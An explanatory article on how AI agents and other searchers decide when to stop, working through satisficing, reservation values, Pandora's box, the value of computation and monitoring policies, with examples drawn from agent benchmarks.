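# How AI agents decide when to stop: standards of good enough, outside budgets, and how to tell them apart

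## What it means for an agent to stop

An agent is a person or program that works on a task in steps, choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones. A person looking for a flat is an agent, and so is a program in which a language model picks the next action. Before each step, the agent must also choose whether to continue or stop. Its stopping rule is whatever determines that choice throughout the task. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first step to the last.

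Someone looking for a flat either signs for it or books another viewing after each visit. A driver planning a route compares roads on a map until one looks good enough to take, so the planning ends before the drive begins. A cook scrubbing a burnt pan checks it after every pass and eventually stops scrubbing.

Both the model and the harness play a part in ending an AI agent's run. The model proposes the next action. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, carries out its actions, counts its steps and can end the run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a run a "trial" and points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

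An example from Anthropic's developer documentation shows how the two interact. A user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first turn Claude runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads the code, edits it, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth turn Claude replies without requesting a tool, which the harness treats as the end of the run. Claude never announces that it has decided to stop. If the user had capped the run at two turns, the harness would have ended it before the edit and returned an error label instead of an answer.

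When Claude finishes after its fourth turn, the ending is voluntary, whereas a cut by the harness at a two-turn limit would be a forced ending. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, let agents end a run themselves with the command DONE if they decided the task was finished, or FAIL if they decided it was infeasible. The harness ended any run that reached a maximum number of steps, which was 15 in the experiments. Agents earned credit for answering FAIL when a task was in fact infeasible.

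Whether a stop counts as voluntary or forced depends partly on the harness. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, classifies a run as forced if the agent uses up its budget of 80 steps or keeps replying with only text. In Claude's loop, a single text-only reply counts as a voluntary stop.

### Four causes of an ending

The cook may have stopped scrubbing because the pan was clean, because the faint stain that remained didn't seem worth ten more minutes, because the enamel had cracked and scrubbing could not help, or because the doorbell rang. An agent's run can end for the same four kinds of reasons.

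| Cause | The run ends when | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| The result meets the standard | quality reaches the level that counts as good enough | the agent, or a user who writes the standard into the task |
| More work is not worth its cost | the expected improvement falls below the price of getting it | the agent weighs the two; the price often comes from outside |
| The task looks hopeless | the agent expects no further work to succeed | the agent, sometimes under outside rules about what counts as proof |
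| The run hits a limit | time, tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), tool calls, steps or money run out | someone outside the agent |

An agent can use its own standard or be given one with the task. In the ordinary case that Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes, Claude judges when the work is complete. A user can instead write down a goal. Each time Claude tries to stop, a second model checks whether the goal has been met and sends Claude back to work if it hasn't. The example in *Loop engineering* combines a standard (a score of 90 or above from Lighthouse, a tool that grades web pages) with a budget ("stop after 5 tries").

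An agent can wrongly conclude that it has met the standard. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), a test of agents that work across several devices, 58.3% of failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task complete. The other 41.7% ran out of budget.

An agent can stop because of cost without having a standard for what is good enough. Suppose it has found a flight for 400 euros. Another search would cost three euros, and the agent expects it to save two on average. The agent should book the flight, even though it never had a target fare.

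Stopping because a task is hopeless is easy to confuse with stopping because of a limit, since an agent that is running out of steps has a reason to call the task impossible. The instructions in *ProSoftArena* (2026), which tests agents on professional software, are meant to separate the two. They allow the agent 55 actions, forbid it to declare failure merely because the cap is near, and require it to try at least two distinct approaches before declaring failure.

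The four causes do not correspond exactly to voluntary and forced endings. *BAGEN* (2026) tested an outside policy that ended a run as soon as the model itself predicted that the task was infeasible. The policy saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens that failed runs would have used, but it lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some of the abandoned runs would have succeeded. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents ended their own runs, but did so because of a stated budget. When the budget doubled, they moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth.

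Logs usually record who ended a run and leave the reason open. *Mind2Act World* (2026) put three models through 900 robot-manipulation runs each:

| Model | Ended by the agent | Hit a limit | Completion flag from the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 460 | 104 | 336 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 385 | 380 | 134 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 829 | 6 | 65 |

One further DeepSeek run needed a manual ruling. Gemini-4-Argon almost never reached a limit, using about 33 of the 150 decisions permitted per run. We can't tell from these counts whether it stopped because it judged its work good enough or because it had given up.

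*iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, sorts failed runs that stopped before the 50-step limit by their score. A run that scored at least 0.67 was a "premature stop", and in a run that scored lower, the agent "gave up". One agent got a fare right but stopped after 8 steps without pressing the button that books the ride, which scored 0.80 and counted as premature. Another stopped a planning task after 44 steps with a score of 0.65, which counted as giving up. But the score only measures how much of the task was done, so an agent that stopped at 0.65 because it believed it had finished would get the same label as one that stopped because it judged that it couldn't finish.

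### Simon's house seller

The theory of stopping at good enough goes back to the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Economists of the 1950s commonly assumed that a decision maker knows the options, can rank every outcome and computes the best choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon asked what a decision maker with limited information and ability to calculate could do instead. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, credit the paper with the first formal account of how such a decision maker chooses.

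In Simon's example, a person selling a house regards any offer of at least 15,000 dollars as satisfactory and any lower offer as unsatisfactory. The value V(p) of an offer p is 1 when p is at least 15,000 and 0 when it is lower. Psychologists call this boundary an aspiration level, which means the same thing as "standard of good enough". When offers come in one at a time, the seller takes the first one whose value is 1.

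Satisficing means searching until an option meets the standard, then taking it without looking for a better one. Simon introduced the word in 1956, a year after the 1955 paper, where it does not occur. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he defined it as forming an aspiration about how good an option should be and ending the search on finding one that good.

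The idea also applies to planning. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow roughly 10²⁴ legal sequences. Because he looked for a "good" move instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each position.

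Simon himself had already raised an obvious objection in a draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953). Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both meet the seller's threshold, so V gives them the same value, but a rational seller would prefer $25,000.

Simon's main answer is that the seller may never have both offers at the same time. If a buyer offers $16,000 and wants a reply before the next buyer turns up, the seller has to choose between $16,000 and whatever might come later. If several offers do arrive on the same day, Simon has the seller take the highest. A satisficer can therefore prefer more money to less, but declines to keep searching for it.

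Simon also argued that the all-or-nothing scale can be a fair approximation when each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the last. Suppose the seller's satisfaction is 60 points at 8,000 dollars, 91 at 16,000 and 97 at 25,000. Treating the two higher prices as equal ignores a difference of only 6 points.

The argument from diminishing value applies to a software agent wherever the last bit of quality is worth little. The argument from sequence is weaker for an agent choosing among web pages, because a page usually stays available, whereas a house buyer may walk away. An agent that has found a good page at step 3 can look at ten more and still come back to it. Looking further then takes only time and money, so the case for stopping early has to rest on saving them.

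In an appendix, Simon worked out how a seller could choose a figure like the 15,000. If the seller knows how likely each offer is on each day, they can calculate the acceptance price that maximises the expected sale price. A reservation value is a standard set so that the expected gain from one more look equals the cost of that look. Simon thought that real sellers lack the information for this calculation, and that they instead start with a high price, watch what offers come in, and adjust.

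In his Nobel lecture, Simon contrasted this with the economist George Stigler's account of shopping for a second-hand car, in which the buyer searches until the cost of searching equals its marginal return. Stigler's buyer has to estimate what further search will bring, while Simon's seller needs only a price and the ability to recognise an offer that reaches it. An onlooker may have trouble telling the two apart, because someone who turns down 14,000 dollars and takes 16,000 could have set the threshold by habit or by careful calculation.

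### The same answer for different reasons

Two agents are looking for a hotel room in Lyon. Each checks one hotel per step, the harness allows five steps, and both see the same prices in the same order: 140, 118, 131, 109 and 96 euros. Agent A stops at the first room that is 100 euros or less. Agent B has no such standard, so it searches until the harness stops it and then returns the cheapest room it has seen. Both return the 96-euro room after five steps, A because the room met its standard and B because it had no steps left.

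If the user raises the limit from 5 steps to 50, A still stops at the fifth hotel and returns the same room. B checks another 45 hotels and, if one of them has a room for 82 euros, returns that. To get a cheaper room from A, the user has to lower the price it accepts.

The difference can be just as hard to see in real systems. The agent in *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) gathers evidence until it judges that it has enough or reaches a limit of 20 rounds. The same final step then assembles the result in either case. Counting was the only way to know that the agent hit the limit in at most 4.7% of queries on any of the four test sets.

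Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, came close to actually running the hotel experiment. They gave agents millions of items to process, such as product listings, with a budget of 5 million tokens and 10 hours, so each agent had to build something that used less of both than asking a language model about every item. In 39 of 60 runs, the agent stopped voluntarily. The harness cut off the other 21 when their tokens ran out. The researchers then repeated those 21 runs with the cut-off disabled, but still told the agents about the budget.

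With more budget, the model Opus 5 raised its average score at detecting AI-written text from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At matching products to shoppers' queries, GPT 5.6 Sol gained only 0.074 and still scored about half of what it does when it answers item by item. Each average comes from two runs, and the repeats started from scratch, so some of the change may be chance. Even so, more budget clearly does not help every run that hits a limit to succeed.

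A larger token budget would not have helped in one of the runs that the agent chose to end. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file, saw the first 49 lines and a warning that the display was cut short, and concluded that there were 49 items. It delivered 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused.

In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents pursue a patient's case over many steps, 1,053 runs ended with the work incomplete. The agent itself chose to stop in 744 of them, and only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. Raising the limit would probably help at most about a fifth of the incomplete runs, unless the agents that quit early were pacing themselves by the limit. How runs ended also varied by model. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the limit, while Inkling, another model, used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs.

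## Working out when more search stops paying

To judge whether an agent stopped too early or too late, an observer has to know when it should have stopped. That question has an exact answer for one common kind of task, in which the agent inspects options one at a time, uses resources on each inspection, and then takes one option.

Economists first studied this problem with shoppers and job seekers. In George Stigler's 1961 account, a shopper decides in advance how many sellers to ask for a price, then buys from the cheapest. John McCall, in papers from 1965 and 1970, let the searcher decide after each offer whether to keep searching. The unemployed worker in McCall's model knows how wages vary from job to job and takes the first offer that reaches a certain wage.

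### The value of one more look

Suppose each option's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each look reveals one option's value and subtracts 0.02 from the final result. The options might be drafts of a report scored from 0 to 1, for a user who thinks another draft is worthwhile only if it raises the score by at least 0.02.

Let z be the value of the best option so far. The next option is better with probability 1 − z. If it is better, its value lies on average halfway between z and 1, which is an improvement of (1 − z)/2. The expected gain from one more look is the product:

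(1 − z) × (1 − z)/2 = (1 − z)²/2

A searcher who already has an option worth 0.5 can expect to gain 0.125 from another look, far more than the 0.02 it costs. With an option worth 0.9, the expected gain is only 0.005. For an option worth z, the expected gain is (1 − z)²/2, which equals the cost of 0.02 when 1 − z = 0.2, so z = 0.8. This is the reservation value, and the searcher should take the first option that reaches it.

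Suppose the first four options are worth 0.55, 0.71, 0.38 and 0.86. After two looks, the best is 0.71 and another look has an expected gain of 0.042, so the searcher continues. After four, the best is 0.86 and the expected gain has dropped to about 0.01, so the searcher stops.

One option in five is worth at least 0.8, so the search takes five looks and costs 0.10 on average. The accepted option is worth between 0.8 and 1, or 0.9 on average. The net value of the search is therefore 0.9 − 0.10 = 0.8.

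The net value equals the reservation value because someone who turns down an offer is in the same position as someone who has just begun to search. They should therefore turn down any offer worth less than a fresh search and accept any worth more. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping, uses this equality to derive the rule.

The method works for other distributions too. If X is the unknown value of the next option and c is the cost of a look, z is the solution of

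c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which X exceeds z, counting zero whenever it doesn't. If X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c is at most 0.5, the solution is z = 1 − √(2c).

| Cost of a look | Reservation value | Average number of looks | Average value accepted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
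| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The reservation value depends on the spread of values as well as the search cost. If all options lay between 0.25 and 0.75, the average would still be 0.5, but the reservation value at a cost of 0.02 would fall from 0.8 to about 0.61, because there would be no options above 0.75 to find.

Stigler's shopper, who fixes the number of looks in advance, would do best with six. The best of six options is worth 0.857 on average, or 0.737 after subtracting 0.12 for the looks. McCall's searcher averages 0.8 after the same kind of deduction, because they can stop as soon as they find a good enough option.

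The cost of past looks doesn't enter the calculation. By the fourth look the searcher has spent 0.08, and that money is gone whether they continue or not. Similarly, having used a million tokens gives an agent no reason to stop or to carry on. The decision depends on what the next tokens will bring and whether the agent is about to run out.

Here, it is enough to consider only one more look. The best option so far never gets worse, so if the next look isn't worthwhile, no later look will be either, and neither will several looks together. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, another chapter of Ferguson's textbook, covers the general class of problems in which looking one step ahead is enough.

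### Deadlines and offers that disappear

The searcher has had no deadline so far, so being able to return to an earlier option makes no difference. A searcher who turned down 0.71 because it was below 0.8 still has the same reason to turn it down later.

Now suppose that looks are free, but there are only five offers and each one disappears when the searcher declines it. Mathematicians call this Moser's problem. Gnedin (2026), in *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution*, traces it to a puzzle by Arthur Cayley about drawing lottery tickets from an urn.

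We can solve this problem by working backward from the last offer. A searcher who reaches the fifth offer must take it, and it is worth 0.5 on average, so they should accept the fourth only if it is worth more than 0.5. Half the time the fourth offer is above 0.5, and its average value is then 0.75. Otherwise the searcher moves on to the fifth and gets 0.5 on average. Having two offers still to come is therefore worth (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625, which is the threshold for the third offer.

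In general, if the offers still to come are worth v, adding one more makes them worth (1 + v²)/2. This gives a threshold of 0.742 for the first offer and 0.695 for the second, so the searcher starts with high standards and lowers them as the deadline approaches.

Gnedin also reports that when the number of offers, n, is large, the searcher accepts an offer that is on average about 2/n below the highest possible value of 1, compared with 1/n for someone who could see all the offers in advance. On average, the search ends about a third of the way through the offers.

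If looking uses no resources and the searcher can return to earlier options, they should take all five looks and choose the best option, because another look can't leave them worse off. The best of five is worth 0.833 on average, compared with 0.775 when offers disappear. Agent B in the hotel example was right to keep searching until the harness stopped it if checking a hotel really used no resources.

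If each look subtracts 0.02 from the payoff and the searcher can return to earlier options, the threshold stays at 0.8 until the deadline. Dean (2017) proves this by working backwards in the lecture slides *Search and Satisficing*. With one option left to inspect, the searcher should look at it only if the best so far is below 0.8. With two left, a searcher below 0.8 should continue, because at least one more look is worthwhile. A searcher above 0.8 should stop, because they would stop after the next look anyway, and the expected gain from that one look is less than 0.02. The same argument applies to any number of remaining options.

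The last case combines a cost for each look, a deadline and offers that disappear. The threshold again falls as the deadline approaches, and it is lower throughout than when looks are free, because a searcher who declines an offer has to pay to see the next one.

| Conditions | 4 offers to come | 3 to come | 2 to come | 1 to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free looks, no return | 0.742 | 0.695 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
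| Free looks, return possible | keep looking | keep looking | keep looking | keep looking |
| Looks cost 0.02, return possible | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Looks cost 0.02, no return | 0.696 | 0.657 | 0.595 | 0.48 |

A deadline can greatly affect a search even when it doesn't change the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 and a limit of five looks, about 33% of searches end without finding an option that meets the standard, and the searcher takes the best one seen. The average net value falls from 0.8 to 0.756. With a limit of ten looks, only 11% of searches fail, and the average net value is 0.792.

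### Options that differ in cost and promise

An agent often knows something about its options before it inspects them. One database may take little effort to query and usually be of some use, while another takes much more effort and rarely has the answer, but settles the question when it does. The agent then has to decide where to look first as well as when to stop.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for a searcher named Pandora who faces a row of closed boxes. Each box has its own opening cost and its own odds for the prize inside, and Pandora may keep only one prize. She calculates a reservation value for each box separately, using the same equation as before. She then follows two rules:

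- If she opens another box, it should be the closed box with the highest reservation value.
- She should stop when the best prize so far is worth more than the reservation value of every closed box.

Boxes A and B below come from Weitzman's example, without his interest rate and delays. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) uses the same simplified pair. Box C is an extra one for illustration.

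| Box | Cost | Prize | Average prize minus cost | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 55 or 100, equally likely | 62.5 | 70 |
| B | 20 | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing | 28 | 140 |
| C | 5 | 90 with probability 0.5, otherwise nothing | 40 | 80 |

To check the figure for A, suppose Pandora already has a prize worth 70. Opening A improves on it by 30 half the time, so the average gain is 15, which equals the cost of opening A. If a box contains a prize R with probability p and is otherwise empty, its reservation value is R − c/p, where c is the cost of opening it. This gives 240 − 20/0.2 = 140 for B and 90 − 5/0.5 = 80 for C.

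Pandora opens B first. If she finds 240, she stops. If B is empty, she opens C. If she finds 90 there, she stops, because 90 is more than A's reservation value of 70. If C is empty too, she opens A and takes whatever it contains. On average, she earns 85 after costs.

Pandora does better to start with B, though most people would probably start with A, which has the highest average prize and never comes up empty. Starting with B gives her a one-in-five chance of finishing at once. If she starts with A, she will always pay for at least two boxes, because B is still worth opening whatever she finds in A (even 100 is less than 140), and the best she can average is 80.

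A box's worst possible contents don't affect when to open it. If A held 10 instead of 55 half the time, its reservation value would still be 70. Weitzman concluded that, other things being equal, a searcher should begin with the riskier options, because an early success makes the rest of the search unnecessary.

This order depends on Pandora being free to open every box. If she may open only one, she should choose A, which earns 62.5 on average. If she may open two, the best plan is B followed by A, which earns 78, even though C comes before A when she may open all three. A tight limit on an agent's tool calls may therefore change which tool it should try first, as well as how long it should search.

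### A fixed standard can be the best policy

If all the boxes are alike, they share one reservation value, and Weitzman's rules reduce to taking the first prize that exceeds it. Dean remarks that this "sounds exactly like satisficing".

Agent A in the hotel example accepted the first room for 100 euros or less. Suppose that room prices in Lyon are equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 180 euros, and that each check costs 2 euros. If the best price so far is 100 euros, the next hotel has a 20% chance of being cheaper, and if it is, it saves 10 euros on average. The expected saving is therefore 2 euros, which equals the cost of the check, so an ideal searcher would use the same 100-euro limit as Agent A.

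As with Simon's house seller, a single run doesn't show whether the agent's standard came from habit or calculation. Raising the cost of each check from 2 euros to 8 would show which, because an agent that recalculates would then accept 120 euros, while one with a standard fixed by habit would still hold out for 100.

The number of hotels in Lyon doesn't affect the calculation, as long as the agent can go back to a room it has already seen. So an agent that examines 5 hotels out of 1,000 isn't necessarily careless.

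### When the odds are unknown

The calculation assumes that the searcher knows what resources each look takes and how the values are distributed. Simon doubted that real sellers have this information, and an agent starting on an unfamiliar task often lacks it too.

Small errors in the threshold do little harm in the example with values between 0 and 1. A searcher who uses a threshold of t gets an average net value of (1 + t)/2 − 0.02/(1 − t). This is 0.8 at the ideal threshold of 0.8, 0.783 at 0.7, and 0.75 at 0.9. A threshold that is much too high does more harm: at 0.95, the search takes 20 looks on average and the net value falls to 0.575.

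A mistaken belief about the best available option can be even more serious. If no option is worth more than 0.7, a searcher who insists on 0.8 will never stop unless something else stops them. The correct threshold would be about 0.53.

A searcher can try to learn the distribution of options while searching. Each look may turn up a good option, and it also shows what kind of options there are. A run of poor options may be bad luck, or it may mean that the searcher should expect less. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that under a large class of learning rules, a searcher can still use reservation values to choose the next option and to decide when to stop.

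Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*. A common way to get a better answer is to generate a fixed number of answers, score each with a second model, and keep the best. Kalayci and colleagues instead treated each answer as a box and used the scores to decide how many to open. Their algorithm estimates the distribution from the scores so far, calculates a deliberately optimistic reservation value, and stops when the best score exceeds it. The optimism makes the algorithm less likely to stop early because the first few answers happened to be poor.

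The tests used 200 prompts, four small open models and two scoring models. In one experiment, the user set the standard as a level of quality relative to the top 1% of answers the model could give to a prompt. The algorithm had to work out the corresponding score for each prompt. For all but the lowest standards, it generated 15% to 35% fewer answers than would be needed to reach the same quality by generating a fixed number for every prompt. The savings were largest for the strictest standards.

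Learning gets harder when the options are related. If one hotel in a district is expensive, its neighbours probably are too, so looking at one hotel changes the reservation values of others. Weitzman's rules assume this doesn't happen. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a result that when options can be related in arbitrary ways, the number of past examples needed to get anywhere near the best policy can grow exponentially with the number of options.

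### Choosing models and tools

*Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses reservation values to decide which of several AI models should answer a query. Its router first uses similar past queries to estimate how well each model will do, which takes little compute. It can then use more compute to get a more accurate estimate. For maths problems, it has the model write the first 20 tokens of its reasoning and another model judge whether that reasoning is on the right track.

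Obtaining an accurate estimate corresponds to opening a box. Unlike Pandora, the router may also choose a model without opening its box. This option makes finding the best policy exactly computationally intractable in general, so Fisch and colleagues used an approximation. They also updated the reservation values after each estimate, because a query that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others.

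The score is how far the chosen model fell short of the best one in hindsight, plus the cost of the estimates. The table averages this score over a range of costs for the accurate estimate, and lower is better.

| Policy | Maths, 2 models | Factual questions, 3 models | General benchmark, over 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy the accurate estimate | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
| Always buy it for every model | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
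| Buy it for the closest contenders | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
| Use reservation values | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

The policy of checking the closest contenders did almost as well in two of the three tests. But it didn't have to decide how many estimates to buy, because Fisch and colleagues gave it the total that the reservation values had produced. In those two tests, most of the benefit seems to have come from knowing how many estimates to buy, rather than which ones.

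Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, studied how many tools to give a language-model agent. Their system, CAM-DF, goes down a list of tools ranked by relevance to the task and decides where to stop. The agent gets only the tools above that point. CAM-DF makes this decision before the agent uses any tool, so unlike Pandora, it can't stop early when the first tool finds the answer.

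The agent scores 1 if it gets every tool the task requires and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for each tool it gets. Suppose the penalty is 0.12 and the task requires the tools ranked first and fourth. Stopping after one, two or three tools gives a negative score, but stopping after four gives 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. A rule that looked only one tool ahead would give the agent no tools, because the first tool alone has no value. CAM-DF therefore learns from past tasks to compare stopping now with the best stopping point further down the list. Training gives more weight to mistakes that lose more of the score.

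Feng and colleagues evaluated the system on 1,343 tasks in five areas. Their main test used 67 customer-service tasks for an online shop. With a penalty of 0.12 per tool, CAM-DF selected 4.3 tools per task on average and achieved an average payoff of 0.400. Using the same number of tools for every task would have achieved 0.300 with the best number chosen in hindsight. Perfect knowledge of the required tools would have achieved 0.513.

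A simple cut-off on the relevance score reached 0.376, and the difference from CAM-DF was small enough to be due to chance. CAM-DF's advantage over simple rules was clearer when tools differed in price and the charges were high. On 28 airline tasks, CAM-DF did no better than giving every task the same number of tools.

The researchers also ran the customer-service agent with only the selected tools, an average of 4.4 of the 7 information tools. It succeeded on 67% of tasks, compared with 58% when it had all seven. This difference could be chance too, so the experiment doesn't show that having fewer tools helped. It does show how much stopping too soon can lower the success rate. When the researchers gave the agent exactly the tools each task required, it succeeded 67% of the time. Removing one of those tools lowered that to 24%.

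## Working out when more thinking stops paying

An agent that is searching learns what another option is worth each time it looks, but an agent that is thinking often already has its options and is trying to work out which is best.

Suppose a driver knows the motorway takes 40 minutes. The back road is equally likely to take 35 minutes or 55, so it averages 45 and the driver would choose the motorway. A traffic report would show which it is today. Half the time, the driver would learn that the back road is faster and save 5 minutes by taking it, so checking saves 2.5 minutes on average and is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If the back road took either 42 or 48 minutes, its average would still be 45, but the report would be useless because the driver would take the motorway in both cases.

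The value of computation is the expected improvement in the final decision from more thinking, minus the time and other resources the thinking uses. If a check takes 2 minutes, its value is half a minute when it is expected to save 2.5 minutes, and minus 2 minutes when it is expected to save nothing. An agent should stop thinking when no further computation has a positive value.

Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, trace the idea that decision makers should count the cost of deliberating to Simon and the statistician I. J. Good. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz later made it a stopping rule for algorithms. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, restate Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 definition. The value of a computation is the improvement the agent can expect if it performs that computation and then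 continues in the best possible way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. The definition includes the later steps because a computation that is useless alone can still be the first step of a worthwhile sequence.

### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

Callaway and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to predict whether a share price will go up or down. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Before answering, the agent can draw samples of evidence. Each sample points up or down and reduces the agent's reward by L. At the start, the agent considers every probability of "up" between 0 and 1 equally likely. After u samples pointing up and d pointing down, it estimates the probability of "up" as (u + 1)/(u + d + 2).

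Suppose the first sample points up. The odds are now 2 to 1, and answering "up" is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

If the agent draws a second sample, it has a 2/3 chance of also pointing up. In that case, the probability of "up" rises to 3/4 and the answer is worth 1/2. Otherwise the evidence is tied and an answer is worth nothing. The average is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as before the second sample. The second sample doesn't help because neither result would make "down" the better answer.

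A third sample can break a tie. It moves the probability to 3/5 one way or the other, which makes an answer worth 1/5. A tie happens a third of the time, so two more samples raise the average payoff from 1/3 to 1/3 + 1/15 = 0.4. They are worthwhile if L is below 1/30. The agent can do better by drawing the third sample only when the second produces a tie. This takes 4/3 extra samples on average, so it is worthwhile if L is below 1/20.

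With a penalty of 0.02 per sample, the second plan is worth 0.373 after penalties, against 0.333 for answering at once. An agent that looks only one step ahead would stop, because it would compare a gain of zero with a penalty of 0.02.

Looking one step ahead was enough for the searcher with a reservation value, because the expected gain from searching could only shrink. Here the gain is 1/3 for the first sample, nothing for the second and 1/15 for the third. Callaway and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which an emergency manager runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. A single simulation may never be enough to rule out an evacuation safely, but two or three could be.

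Their remedy uses two figures that are easy to calculate, the gain from one more sample and the gain from knowing the true probability of "up". After the first sample, the first gain is zero and the second is 1/6, which would raise the average payoff to 0.5. The benefit of further sampling must lie between the two. The method estimates it as a weighted average, subtracts a weighted cost, and learns the weights from many simulated tasks. With up to 29 samples allowed, it came within 5.2% of the best possible policy at every cost tested. Wherever the best policy drew more than one sample, the method beat the one-step rule by 7% to 36%. When a sample cost 0.1 or more, the one-step figure predicted the value of computation perfectly, because the agent should then draw one sample and answer.

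### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

An anytime algorithm returns its best answer so far whenever someone interrupts it. Many route planners work this way, finding a route quickly and then shortening it for as long as they run. The sampling agent also qualifies, because it can answer after any number of samples.

A performance profile gives the expected quality of the answer after each amount of computing. For the sampling agent, it looks like this:

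| Samples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff before costs | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.444 |

The simplest way to use a profile is to fix the running time in advance. If each sample lowers the payoff by 0.02, three samples are best, with a net payoff of 0.34. An agent that watches the samples arrive and draws the third only if the first two tie does better, averaging 0.353.

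Setting the running time in advance works well when an algorithm improves at much the same rate on every run. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that AI problem-solving is seldom so consistent. They propose checking progress during the run and deciding at each check whether to continue.

### A monitoring policy solved backwards

A monitoring policy is a table that gives a decision, continue or stop, for every combination of time used and quality reached. Building one requires knowing the value of each quality level, how much value is lost as time passes, and the odds of moving from one quality level to another in a single step. The odds come from records of past runs.

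Suppose a program is planning a delivery round and starts with a rough plan. Compared with the usual round, a rough plan saves 20 euros, a fair one 22 and a good one 40. Each minute of planning costs 3 euros, and the van leaves after three minutes at the latest. With each minute of planning, a rough plan has a 50% chance of becoming fair, and a fair plan has a 50% chance of becoming good.

The calculation starts at the end and works back:

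1. After three minutes the program has to stop, so the plans are worth 20, 22 and 40.
2. After two minutes, a fair plan has an even chance of ending at 22 or 40. That averages 31, or 28 after paying for the minute, so the program should continue. A rough plan would average 21, or 18 after the cost, so the program should stop and take the 20.
3. After one minute, a rough plan leads with equal chances to a position worth 20 or one worth 28. That averages 24, or 21 after the cost, which is better than stopping at 20. A fair plan leads to 28 or 40, which comes to 31.
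4. At the start, the rough plan leads to 21 or 31. After the cost, continuing is worth 23.

| Plan so far | At the start | After 1 minute | After 2 minutes | After 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | continue (23) | continue (21) | stop (20) | stop (20) |
| Fair | continue (32.5) | continue (31) | continue (28) | stop (22) |
| Good | stop (40) | stop (40) | stop (40) | stop (40) |

The policy earns 23 euros on average. Always running for three minutes would earn 21.75, and no other fixed time does better. A one-step rule would never start, because the first minute costs 3 euros and improves the plan by only 1 euro on average, so it would earn 20.

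Hansen and Zilberstein proved that the one-step rule is optimal if the expected improvement from another step never grows as quality rises and the cost of time never falls. The delivery example breaks the first condition because another minute is worth 1 euro when the plan is rough and 9 euros when it is fair.

They also allowed for the cost of checking. If pausing to evaluate its plan costs 1 euro, the program should run for two minutes, check once, and continue only if the plan is fair. This earns 22 euros. If a check costs 2 euros, the program should run for all three minutes without checking.

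In practice, measuring quality is often the hard part. Hansen and Zilberstein describe a program looking for the shortest tour of a set of cities. The best tour may be 100 miles long in one problem and 250 in another, so a tour of 260 miles could be nearly perfect or very poor. Measuring its quality would require the length of the best tour, which the program is still trying to find.

Building a profile also takes a lot of computation. In *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (2018), Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein noted that it often means solving more than a thousand problems to completion, and starting again whenever the algorithm changes. They instead fitted a curve to the progress of the current run and extrapolated it. On tours of 50 to 90 cities, how far ahead the program looked mattered much more than whether its forecast came from a stored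 profile or a fitted curve. With a stored profile, the one-step rule lost 34% to 57% of the achievable value, while a policy solved backwards from the same kind of profile lost 2% to 4%. With the fitted curve, the program lost 14% to 37% when it considered only the next step, and 1% to 2% when it looked for the best point anywhere ahead.

### A learned stopping rule for robots

In motion planning, a robot's planner looks for a path around obstacles. Its first path is often a detour, and it may later find a gap that makes the path much shorter. These jumps make its progress hard to extrapolate.

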